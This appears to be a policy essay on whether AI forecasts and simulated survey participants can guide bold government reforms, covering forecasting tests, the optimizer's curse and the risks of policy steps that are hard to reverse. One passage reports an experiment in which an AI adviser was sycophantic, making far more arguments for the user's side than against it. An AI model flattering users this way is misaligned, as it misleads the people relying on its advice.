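Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from predicting the average and 47% lower than the error from predicting zero. A trial's result is only an estimate of the true effect, so even a perfect forecast of that effect would seem slightly wrong. To correct for this in the last column, Vivalt subtracted the squared standard error of each result from the squared forecast error. She could do this for 538 of the questions, and on those Astra's error was 55% lower than the error from predicting the average.

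A few very inaccurate forecasts account for much of the remaining error. If every forecast had been off by 0.053, the mean squared error would have been about 0.003 instead of 0.021. A government that relied on these forecasts would usually have a roughly correct prediction but would occasionally have a very wrong one.

It would therefore help officials to know in advance which forecasts to distrust. A forecaster is well calibrated if results fall inside its 80% ranges about 80% of the time. For five of the six models, 74.7% to 82.9% of results fell inside these ranges. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, at 65.3%. The models also tended to give wider ranges on questions where their errors were larger, so an official could use the width of the range to decide which proposals most need a trial.

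The ranges might also help a government that follows Listokin's advice to try bold policies when it can reverse them, because such a government cares about how well a policy could turn out as well as its average effect. When Vivalt ranked the treatments by the top of their range instead of their expected effect, between 21% and 40% of the top tenth changed. But some treatments may have ranked high by this measure only because their trials were small, so their results could vary more by chance.

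Governments often predict a policy's effect from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Vivalt tested this kind of prediction on an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes. She took 47 pairs of a programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same pair. The median error was 0.093 and the mean squared error was 0.095, both much larger than Astra's. But the two sets of studies differ, and the older results may have been harder to predict. The comparison with simple rules on the same questions is therefore better evidence.

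Vivalt also checked whether the models had already been exposed to the results. She excluded papers whose findings had come out early, such as at a seminar, and prompted the models to report any results they could recall. They reported none for the papers she kept but identified some from papers she had excluded. Each model still beat the average-effect rule after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those it had predicted best. Leaked results are therefore unlikely to explain the models' success.

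The errors are still large compared with the effects of many of the small steps an incremental government takes. The ministry might hope that a slightly higher subsidy would raise the share finding work from 50% to 52%. If the forecast had a typical error, the ministry could not use it to tell whether the change would help. Forecasts are more useful for choosing which of several quite different proposals to test. They may also be less accurate for a minister's rough idea than for these experiments, because Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer.

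### Ranking policies and measuring their effects

In a 2026 *Nature* article, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to simulate 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave the model the experiments' materials and had it answer as various kinds of American would. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies that were not public when OpenAI trained the model. For a set of megastudies, which test many treatments at once on a large group of people, the correlation was lower but similar to that of expert forecasters.

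But the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that the simulated effects were around twice as large as the real ones. This overestimation matters less for choosing between two messages than for deciding whether a policy is worth its cost. Suppose a hiring subsidy pays for itself only if it raises employment by 3 percentage points. A simulated effect of 5 points would seem to justify it, but the real effect might be 2.5. The ministry could halve every prediction, but it would need trial results to know whether halving was right for hiring subsidies. Bickley also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

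Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4o simulate committees and leaders with advisers in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulated treatment effect had the same direction as the effect in human groups in five of six comparisons, although its size was sometimes wrong.

Comprehensive planning also requires predicting how policies affect one another. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues tried to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. They reproduced 76% of the main effects (the effect of changing one thing) but only 47% of the interactions (where the effect of one change depends on another). A plan that changes 20 policies at once has 190 pairs that might interact. GPT-4 is an old model and these were psychology experiments, so the results may not apply to newer models or to policies. But interactions are the reason to plan policies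 together, so a planner needs more evidence on them than on single policies.

### Why realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether a government would be justified in trusting a simulation because the simulated people answer much like real ones. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either took part in one of 11 exercises meant to change their views or behaviour on climate change, or served as a control group. Three language models simulated each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to take action.

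The models predicted real people's individual answers almost as closely as two standard regressions did. On a 100-point scale, the models missed by an average of 24.3 to 26.1 points, and the regressions by 23.0 and 23.7. But when Li and Ji compared the effects of the exercises, the models' errors averaged about 9 points, 2.1 times the regressions' average of about 4.4.

This is possible because a treatment effect is the difference between two groups, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. If a model scores everyone 20 points too high, with or without the exercise, its answers are unrealistic but its estimate of the effect is exactly right. If it scores people 5 points too high with the exercise and 5 too low without it, its answers are much more realistic but its estimate of the effect is off by 10 points. A stronger model could make either mistake.

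Li and Ji then chose instructions for the simulation as a ministry might, judging them by how realistic the answers were. Showing the models examples from similar people made the answers most realistic, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For one model, the error in the estimated effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour reduced the error in eight of nine cases, but a ministry that judged only by realism might not have chosen this method.

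The models had the most trouble predicting behaviour. People who believed more strongly in climate change were only slightly more likely to act in the human data, with a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.39 in one model's answers. When Li and Ji rewrote the persuasive texts to argue the opposite, the simulated attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but the simulated actions followed no clear pattern. Trouble predicting behaviour is a serious weakness for policy work, because most policies aim to change what people do.

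In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19 and measured behaviour that officials had verified. The Swedish trial offered one group 200 kronor (about $24), and the Ghanaian trial showed some villagers videos offering about $3 or $10. The researchers set aside 60% of each trial to score the predictions.

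In that part of the Swedish trial, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models with extra training on other vaccination studies and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, with no extra training, predicted 4.2 points, but its training data may have included the published result.

The researchers also trained the four models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. The models matched the vaccination rates of most groups well but copied the pilot's chance errors. A simple comparison within the Swedish pilot put the effect of the payment at only 1.6 points, and the models predicted between 1.6 and 2.8. The Ghana pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each treatment, and in its data the larger cash offer seemed to reduce vaccination. Batistoni and colleagues could not distinguish the errors of the pilot-trained models from those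 of the pilot's own estimates or of a forecast of no effect, neither of which used a model.

They found that a different design for the Ghanaian trial would have improved precision much more. The trial's sample was concentrated in 45 villages, and spreading the same number of people across all the available villages would have cut the standard error of the estimate by 31% to 41%. For a ministry with a fixed budget, a better-designed trial may be more useful than simulated participants.

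Both studies used older or smaller models. Li and Ji ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all budget versions. Batistoni and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o and open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All of these are older than GPT-5.1, the least accurate model in Vivalt's test, so the results are little evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do in the same simulations. But the models' age can't fully explain the poor results, because GPT-4 is older still and did well on American survey experiments. Those experiments mostly measured how people responded to text, which may be easier to predict than whether a Ghanaian villager will go to a clinic.

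The method may matter too. A model asked directly for an effect can draw on information about earlier trials, while a model simulating a villager is supposed to use only what a villager would know. None of these studies ran both methods with the same current model on the same trials, so it is unclear how much of Vivalt's better result comes from the method rather than the models.

### What larger models improve

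Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied which weaknesses shrink as models grow. They tested 85 small models whose training used different amounts of compute, or total calculation, over a hundredfold range. They then used 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate what further growth would bring. On average, the models' error followed the rule

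log(error) ≈ α + β × log(compute)

where β is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about the same proportion.

AI models' simulations of survey answers improved steadily, most reliably for people whom English-language websites cover well. Differences in models' general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis. A government in a poorly covered country therefore can't assume that a generally better model will simulate its citizens better.

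Predictions about individuals over many years improved more slowly. The models predicted Americans' survey answers in 2019 from answers the same people had given since 1986. The best model was right 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimated that another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times more compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. These estimates are discouraging for attempts to simulate the effects of a pension reform over several decades.

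Larger AI models are not expected to do better on at least a third of the tasks that involved choices in psychology experiments. One of these tasks concerned risk aversion, the preference for a safe option over a gamble that pays more on average. Another tested how people use their experience of one option to judge similar ones. The effects of insurance, savings and pension policies depend on how people treat risk, and the effects of any unfamiliar policy depend on how people learn. Larger models had no clear advantage on these two tasks even after extra training on the experiments, although only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer received that training.

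*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 20 sets of surveys and experiments, and also found that larger models scored steadily higher. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than giving every answer an equal share, and 100 meant a perfect match with the human answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Letting models reason for longer before answering did not improve their scores.

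These two studies measured how closely models match people's answers, which Li and Ji found to be a poor guide to treatment effects. Ziems and colleagues also excluded models with the later training that produces chatbots and reasoning systems. Vivalt's results are more relevant to policy. They show a clear improvement since GPT-5.1 but little difference among the newer models, with Opus 4.6 almost as accurate as Astra on the same questions.

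### From a trial to a whole country

Nearly all of this evidence comes from randomised trials. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt considered before her final checks, 37 used some form of random assignment. The other two, on school phone bans and on limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, compared changes in places with and without the rule. A trial normally changes one thing for some people while wages, taxes, courts and most prices stay the same, whereas a comprehensive plan changes many of these at once.

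People also adapt to a policy once they understand it. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical model fitted under one policy may fail under another, because the old data reflect what people expected at the time. This became known as the Lucas critique, and inflation is the usual example. Suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. People expect inflation of 2%, so in the occasional year when it reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A model that has seen only those years will predict that a government can keep unemployment at 4% by keeping inflation at 4%. The prediction may hold for a year. Once workers and employers expect 4% inflation and set wages accordingly, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country is left with higher inflation.

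A year-long trial would have given the same wrong answer. Current language models can draw on Lucas's argument, since it is standard in macroeconomics textbooks, but to correct a forecast they would have to estimate how quickly people will adapt to the new policy, and data from the old policy contain little information about that. The problem is usually smaller for small or temporary changes, because people have less reason to adjust. Few employers would reorganise their hiring around a one-year increase in a subsidy, but if the increase were large and permanent, some might wait to hire applicants until they had been unemployed long enough to qualify.

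Even if nobody changed their expectations, a policy could have a different effect on a whole country than on a few participants. A town might have 1,000 long-term unemployed people and 500 suitable jobs. The ministry offers the subsidy for 100 of these people, chosen at random, and 70 find work instead of the usual 50. The other 900 compete for the remaining 430 jobs, so about 48% of them find work. The trial shows a gain of 22 percentage points. If the ministry then extends the subsidy to everyone and the number of jobs stays at 500, the gain is zero.

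Even if a model predicted this trial perfectly, a ministry that used the prediction to estimate the national effect would be off by 22 points. A real subsidy would probably create some jobs, so the national effect would be in between. Researchers can measure part of the difference by assigning the subsidy to whole towns, but that doesn't capture changes in national wages or in the taxes that fund the subsidy. In a larger reform, institutions change as well. For example, the effect of freeing factories to choose their own products depends on whether banks will lend to them and courts will enforce their contracts.

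A reform that covers a whole country also leaves no comparison group within the country. Economists can compare the country with similar ones, and models may help estimate what would have happened without the reform. Vivalt mentions work by Chetty and colleagues (2026), who use "digital twins" to predict how people in job training would have fared without it. But such predictions come from data on the existing economy, which a whole-system reform would change.

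AI forecasts of large reforms are hard to check. Vivalt could check the models' calibration because she had hundreds of questions with new answers. There have been far fewer whole-system reforms, and the results of past ones are in the models' training data, so a model that correctly describes what happened to Poland after 1990 may be repeating that data. New reforms would be a fair test, but they are rare and their full effects can take decades to appear. There is therefore no comparable record for judging an 80% range for such a reform, though it may look just like the ranges in Vivalt's study.

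### Hayek's argument and the AI reply

Hayek argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners lack local knowledge. A mechanic, for example, knows which machine is about to fail, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. Acemoglu (2023) calls Hayek's argument a powerful critique of central planning and quotes his remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Acemoglu's essay also appeared in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*

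A market price reveals a shortage, as it might have done with grain in China. It also leads the buyers who can most easily manage with less to cut back, whereas a planner would have to work out who those buyers were.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) write in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI may weaken both parts of this argument. It can turn local knowledge that people could not previously write down into data that others can use. For example, sensors and an AI model might detect the sound of a failing machine that only the mechanic used to recognise. AI also lets decision-makers process much more information. Goldfarb's published discussion of their work, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, explains that their economic model has a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs". Once headquarters can obtain the local knowledge, it no longer needs to leave the decision to the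 person who had it.

The theory predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with this. But a firm is easier to plan centrally than a country, because its senior managers can see outside prices and compare the firm with its competitors, and it may lose customers to them if it centralises too much. A national planner who replaced markets would lose those signals.

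AI also helps more with knowledge that already exists than with knowledge people have yet to acquire. A shopkeeper may not know whether customers will accept a substitute until she runs out of the usual product. People may also not want to share what they know. Local officials in China hid their grain figures out of fear, and a better model in Beijing would have worked from the same false reports unless it had another source, such as satellite images. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can weaken people's incentive to develop their skills. If mechanics stop learning how machines fail, fewer people will be able to notice when the central system is wrong.

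Markets don't always spread information widely either. Acemoglu pointed out in 2023 that Google and Microsoft were leading the development of generative AI and that both were in the business of centralising information. Even if a country rejects central planning, a few companies could therefore still hold much of its information.

### A simulated planner against simulated markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a central planner with markets in a computer simulation. The simulation generated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, and scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and administrative cost. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted output and prices over ten rounds. An enhanced market had extra ways to smooth prices and cushion shortages.

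The planner worked out how much each sector should produce by solving an equation from input-output economics,

x = Ax + d

where x is total output, d is what final users want, and Ax is what the sectors use up in making their products. If an economy had only electricity, and power stations used 20% of it themselves, meeting a final demand of 80 units would require 100 units of output. The planner did this for 150 sectors at once, using estimates of demand that were off by about 3% on average.

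The planner had the lowest loss in every simulated economy. Its average loss was 0.102 in the first ten, compared with 0.268 for the enhanced market and 0.307 for the ordinary one. In five further economies the figures were 0.110, 0.270 and 0.313. An automated search found no shocks that made the planner do worse than a market, although it tried only a few steps for each type of economy.

Fernández Salguero argues that these results do not show that planning is better, because several rules favoured the planner. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and none could enter at any price, while the planner could set production in every sector. The planner also received the full table of what each industry needs from the others, which is close to assuming away Hayek's problem. The program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, and gave the planner,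 but not the markets, a rule for supplying essential goods that closely matched the scoring.

The scoring could also make shortages in the planner's output look smaller than they were. In the electricity example, the program would compare all 100 units with the final demand of 80, though power stations use up 20 of them. And the firms did not have to buy the materials they used, which made production easier for them than in reality.

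The simulation shows that the calculations needed for planning take little computing time. The entire test ran in under seven seconds on an ordinary program, and a separate calculation for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero places the main difficulties in data, incentives, conflicting goals and change over time. The test included a penalty that made only one kind of exaggerated report unprofitable, and it did not establish how the planner would perform once people learned to get around its rules.

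## How modelling and optimisation can enlarge the steps governments take

Calculation is now so easy that a government can get a forecast for any reform it can describe, including reforms unlike anything it has tried. Its decision to act on the forecast should depend partly on how uncertain the forecast is. A government that misjudges this uncertainty is likely to misjudge how large a step to take.

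### Why early steps should often be bold

In *Searching for Good Policies* (2008), the political economist Steven Callander uses a mathematical model to work out the best size for a policy step. In the model, policies lie along a line, and voters want a particular outcome. They know what the present policy produces and how outcomes tend to move as policy changes. They don't know exactly what an untried policy will do, and their uncertainty grows with its distance from the nearest policy they have tried. Callander represents this uncertainty with a Brownian motion, a jagged random path, so a change in the right direction can still make things worse.

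Let D be the distance between the present outcome and the goal. Each unit of policy change brings the outcome m closer to the goal on average and adds s to the variance, a measure of how widely the results could spread. If the loss is the squared distance from the goal, the expected loss from a step of size x is

(D − mx)² + sx

The first term is the gap that voters expect to remain, and the second is the risk they take. Making the step slightly longer reduces the first term at a rate of 2m(D − mx) and increases the second at a rate of s. The best step is the one at which these rates are equal:

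x = D/m − s/(2m²)

If D is less than s/(2m), the formula gives a negative number, and voters should keep the present policy.

Lindblom also thought that uncertainty grows as policy moves away from experience, but Callander does not share his conclusion that governments should take small steps. A country far from its goal should take a large step, and the formula sets no upper limit. Callander finds that early experiments are "large, often bold". Small steps come later, once a policy has overshot the goal and voters can search between two policies they have tried. Results between those policies are less uncertain because voters know what happens at both ends. If s is 16 and the two policies are 8 units apart, the variance halfway between them is 32. It would be 64 if voters had tried only one of them.

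Callander opens with the example of the US Federal Reserve's 1979 decision to target growth in the money supply. The results were mixed, and the Federal Reserve dropped the policy three years later. But the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that the policy taught policymakers a great deal because it was so radical.

Bold searches can also end badly. In Callander's simulations, between 17% and 50% of searches got stuck, because unlucky results made voters unwilling to try again. His voters care only about the present period, so they ignore what a trial might teach later generations. *Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2015) studied a similar model in which decision-makers look one period ahead. Radical and incremental experiments alternated for a while, but eventually a radical experiment failed so badly that nobody tried another.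 A government that takes too large a step may therefore discourage later governments from taking good ones.

### A planner who underestimates the uncertainty

Suppose a country is 10 units from its goal, each unit of change brings it 1 unit closer on average, and s is 16. The best single step is 10 − 16/2 = 2. A planner whose model wrongly sets s at 4 will choose a step of 10 − 4/2 = 8.

| Expected loss | No step | Step of 2 | Step of 8 |
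|---|---|---|---|
| One period, according to the planner's model | 100 | 72 | 36 |
| One period, in reality | 100 | 96 | 132 |
| Ten periods, if the step is permanent | 1,000 | 960 | 1,320 |
| Ten periods, if the government can undo the step free after the first | 1,000 | about 629 | about 645 |

In the last row, the government sees the result after one period and keeps the new policy only if it is closer to the goal than the old one. The planner's mistake leads to a loss of 360 if the step is permanent, but only about 16 if the government can undo it. Overconfidence is therefore harmful mainly when a government can't go back.

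After the first period, the large step has a slightly lower expected loss than the small one, about 57 a period compared with 59. Over twenty periods, the large step would do slightly better overall because, as Listokin argued, a wider range of results helps a government that can drop the bad ones. A planner who knew the true uncertainty, and knew that the step was reversible, would choose a step of about 4, with an expected ten-period loss of about 579. So reversibility justifies a step larger than 2, but not as large as 8.

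The planner may also change policies that the government should leave alone. If the country were only 6 units from its goal, making no change would be best, with a loss of 36. The planner would instead take a step of 4, and the true expected loss would be 68.

Officials may also be wrong about m, the average gain from each unit of change. If m is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the best step in the original example falls from 2 to 1.6. Callander similarly proves that voters in his model take smaller first steps when they are unsure how strongly outcomes respond to policy. If a model reports only one figure for a policy's effect, officials can't see this reason for caution.

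But a good model might actually reduce the uncertainty. If better information brought s down from 16 to 4, the step of 8 would be right, and the expected loss would be 36. A government that distrusted the model and took a step of 2 would have an expected loss of 72. So a large step based on a model can be right, depending on whether the model has made the results more predictable or has only made them look that way.

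### The optimizer's curse

A government can be overconfident even if each of its forecasts is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest forecast will, on average, turn out worse than its forecast. Some forecasts are too high by chance and others too low, and the ones that are too high are more likely to rank first.

Suppose a ministry compares policies that are all equally good. Its forecast errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows how much, on average, the ministry overestimates the policy that looks best.

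| Policies compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |

A committee that compares ten policies already tends to overestimate the value of the one it picks, and software that searches a thousand roughly doubles the overestimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer may still be making good decisions, even though it overestimates their value. If the thousand policies are all equally good, it doesn't matter which one the ministry picks. But if the present policy is just as good and the ministry pays 10 to replace it, expecting a gain of 16, it loses the 10.

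The overestimate is smaller when some options are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article gives figures for a choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the overestimate averages 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error. If each is better than the next by one standard deviation, the average falls to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard deviations, these figures are 0.21 and 92%.

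The overestimate is also smaller when the forecasts share their errors, as they probably do when one AI model assesses a thousand versions of the same tax. If the correlation between errors is 0.75, the overestimates are half those in the table. But the shared error remains, and the ministry can't discover it by comparing the versions.

### Why the curse favours unfamiliar policies

Forecast errors are usually larger for policies far from experience, which can lead an optimiser to choose a bad policy because its benefits were overestimated. Suppose the ministry compares ten small changes to the present policy, with a forecast error of 2, and ten sweeping reforms, with a forecast error of 10. All twenty are equally good. On average, the best-looking small change will appear 3.1 better than it is, and the best-looking reform 15.4 better. An optimiser that uses only the forecasts will therefore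 nearly always recommend a sweeping reform, even if nobody prefers large steps.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian, which means that it combines the forecast with what the ministry already had reason to believe. The ministry moves each forecast towards the average result of similar policies, and moves unreliable forecasts further. Let g be the average gain from such policies, τ the standard deviation of their true gains, and σ the standard deviation of the forecast error. If both follow a normal distribution, then

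adjusted forecast = g + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (forecast − g)

Suppose similar policies have gained nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 5. For a small change with a forecast gain of 6 and an error of 2, the adjustment keeps 86% of the forecast gain, or 5.2. For a reform with a forecast gain of 15 and an error of 10, it keeps only 20%, or 3. The small change is the better choice after the adjustment.

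But the answer depends on how much the true results of past policies are assumed to vary. Those of sweeping reforms may vary more than those of small changes, as they do in Callander's model. If the standard deviation for sweeping reforms is 10 instead of 5, the reform keeps half of its forecast gain, or 7.5, and is again the better choice. The adjustment therefore does not always favour small steps.

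Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that an adjustment of this kind reduced bias in evaluations at the technology company Meta. A company that runs many experiments can use them to estimate how much true effects vary, but a government has far fewer sweeping reforms to learn from. It therefore has the least evidence to base the adjustment on for sweeping reforms, where the adjustment matters most.

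### Selection and deception in public works

Flyvbjerg has long argued that cost overruns in public works are too one-sided to be honest mistakes, since honest errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, which he wrote with Dirk Bester, reports that estimates of costs and benefits are inaccurate and biased, which seriously distorts how governments spend money.

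Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that the optimizer's curse would produce the same pattern without any dishonesty. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for inclusion in Sweden's transport plan and treated the official estimates of costs and benefits as the true values. They then added random errors and selected the 100 projects that appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. With errors of about 30%, the selected projects had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%, although the forecasts for all 461 were unbiased. With errors of 50%, the averages were around 30%.

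They also found that a stricter test makes the disappointment worse. A government that has had overruns might approve only projects with a higher ratio of forecast benefits to costs. The projects that pass will be better on average, but their forecasts will also be more inflated.

Eliasson and Fosgerau found that even with large forecast errors, the selected projects were much better than projects picked at random, so they do not conclude that governments should ignore forecasts. Likewise, an AI search through a thousand policies may well find a better one than a search through ten, but the government will still be disappointed if it budgets for the full forecast.

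The simulations show that selection could explain the overruns, but not that it does. In *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, Parra López (2026) compared forecast and actual returns on transport projects financed by three development banks, including the World Bank, and found no bias on most measures. He suggests that this is because the banks assess projects that other people propose and build, and must review the results afterwards. He therefore thinks strategic misrepresentation is a more likely cause of bias elsewhere than honest optimism. If selection always caused a large bias, it should have appeared in the banks' forecasts too. Selection may have had little effect there because the forecasts were more accurate or because the banks turned down few of the projects they assessed.

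### A missile scientist's population forecasts

The argument so far assumes that a government wants the policy with the best results. Leaders may also want a large scheme because voters can see it. A minister can announce a new railway years before anyone knows whether it was worth building, and by then a successor may be responsible for it. Flyvbjerg uses the term "political sublime" for the pleasure politicians take in building monuments to themselves. *Preemptive Policy Experimentation* (2014) describes how an office-holder may also try a policy because its result will influence what a successor chooses. A precise forecast can help leaders with any of these motives defend a scheme they already wanted.

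China's one-child policy is the closest historical case of a model leading a government to take a larger step. During the 1970s, a campaign for later marriage and fewer births helped reduce fertility from almost six births per woman to fewer than three. By the middle of the decade, the government was promoting a limit of two children. Song Jian, a missile scientist, then used computers to project China's population and calculated that, at three births per woman, it would exceed 3 billion by 2050.

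*Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces Song's influence. Song adapted work by the Club of Rome, a group known for its computer models of the limits to economic growth. Between 1978 and 1980 he persuaded China's leaders that limiting almost every couple to one child was "the only way out". According to Marketplace (2010), Greenhalgh's later book describes how he "wowed" officials at important meetings with his projections. His standing also helped. According to a review in *Science*, excerpted in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), Song was a protégé of Mao's trusted science adviser, and the leadership had a renewed faith in empirical methods.

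The projection showed what would happen if fertility stayed at three children per woman, though fertility had roughly halved in ten years. It couldn't show officials whether a one-child limit was better than a gentler policy, because that depended on how families would respond and on how much hardship the limit would cause.

Song's work probably made the step larger, but it is hard to say by how much. China's leaders already wanted fewer births, and Greenhalgh writes that the appeal to science broke a political logjam, which suggests that some of them were looking for a way to act. They might have adopted a strict limit without him. The consequences were hard to undo in any case. China allowed all couples two children from 2016, but births soon fell again, and the change came too late for many parents affected by the old limit.

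### Do models make officials bolder?

There is little direct evidence that AI makes officials bolder. An experiment could test this by giving a model's advice to only some officials and comparing the size of the reforms each group chooses. The available experiments mostly study students, executives or members of the public, and their results conflict.

Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test how people respond to evaluations of development programmes. Their paper, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, is the most relevant study of officials, although it did not involve AI. Before seeing any results, policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than researchers did, and were more certain despite knowing less about them. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad news, and paid little attention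 to the ranges of uncertainty around the results.

In the planner example, an official who ignores the uncertainty treats s as zero. She would move the full 10 units to the goal even if her model's stated uncertainty were accurate, and the true expected loss would be 160.

Older experiments suggest that people overrate the help they get from models. In *What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (Davis, Kottemann and Remus, 1991), people scheduled production in a simulated factory, some with a "what-if" tool that let them test a decision before making it. About half of the participants did better with the tool and the rest did worse, but all except one believed that it helped. Many still believed this after seeing their poor results. In *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo), people who helped build a model had inflated expectations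 of success, and people with higher expectations were less inclined to think further before deciding.

In a more recent experiment, described in the *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, while the others talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. This is a reason for ministries to be wary of replacing meetings with chatbots, but the experiment covered only one share over one month, and it tested forecasts rather than decisions.

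In the largest experiment, AI advice moderated people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including investing money and deciding how far to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with an AI model. The model was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

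If officials responded in the same way, talking to a model would make ministers who favoured sweeping reform slightly less ambitious and cautious ministers slightly more ambitious. But the participants also became more confident that they had chosen well. Some of this added confidence was justified, because they improved on tasks with a correct answer, but it could still make a minister slower to accept that a reform has failed.

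Advice can also impress people without affecting what they do. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated about the same amount to charity whether they had consulted an AI model, a person or nobody. Governments often disregard formal analysis too. According to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy (2022), the few studies of cost-benefit analysis found that governments rarely choose the highest-ranked projects. Defenders of the method reply that its main use is to eliminate some of the worst projects.

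### When a model would advise caution

A well-calibrated model might make governments more cautious. Before seeing any evidence, policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's experiments were more certain than researchers, so the overconfident planner in the example could easily be a minister with no model. If she assumes that s is 4 and a model correctly estimates it at 16, she should reduce her step from 8 to 2. The same model would give an overly timid minister reason to take a larger step. It would improve either minister's decision, provided that she used the range as well as the central forecast.

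Vivalt's test of AI forecasts gives some support for this, as five of the six models had well-calibrated ranges. But models that are well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' forecasts of share returns were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow.

The optimizer's curse also means that ranges that are reliable across all proposals may be unreliable for the one ranked highest. Suppose again that ten policies are equally good, the forecast errors are independent, and each policy's 80% range has an 80% chance of containing the true value. The policy with the highest forecast has usually been overestimated, and its range contains the true value only about 35% of the time. With a hundred policies, the top policy's range almost never contains the true value.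 A model that adjusted its forecasts as Smith and Winkler recommend would avoid this problem, but it could get the same calibration score across all proposals as a model that didn't. To tell the two apart, a ministry would have to check the results of the proposals that each model ranked highest.

Ministers can also choose which model to consult. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, gave two OpenAI models the same information about the available products. GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o did. A minister who wanted a sweeping reform could put the same question to several models and publish the boldest answer.

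## What AI does to noticing and reversing a mistake

A minister who acts on an overly bold forecast can still recover if the government notices the mistake in time and reverses it. Governments hope to use AI for this too. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has one of the most ambitious plans, a single system to help write laws, enforce them and measure their effects.

### The UAE's regulatory intelligence system

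Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced the system in April 2025. According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, AI would "regularly suggest updates" to the law, speed up legislation by as much as 70% and create a "comprehensive legislative plan" for local and federal law.

*The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) gave more detail a month later. The system would simulate a rule's effects before the government issued the rule and measure them in real time afterwards. It would enforce rules immediately through direct links to government databases and shorten the legislative cycle from months to weeks. Human legislators would still approve every rule.

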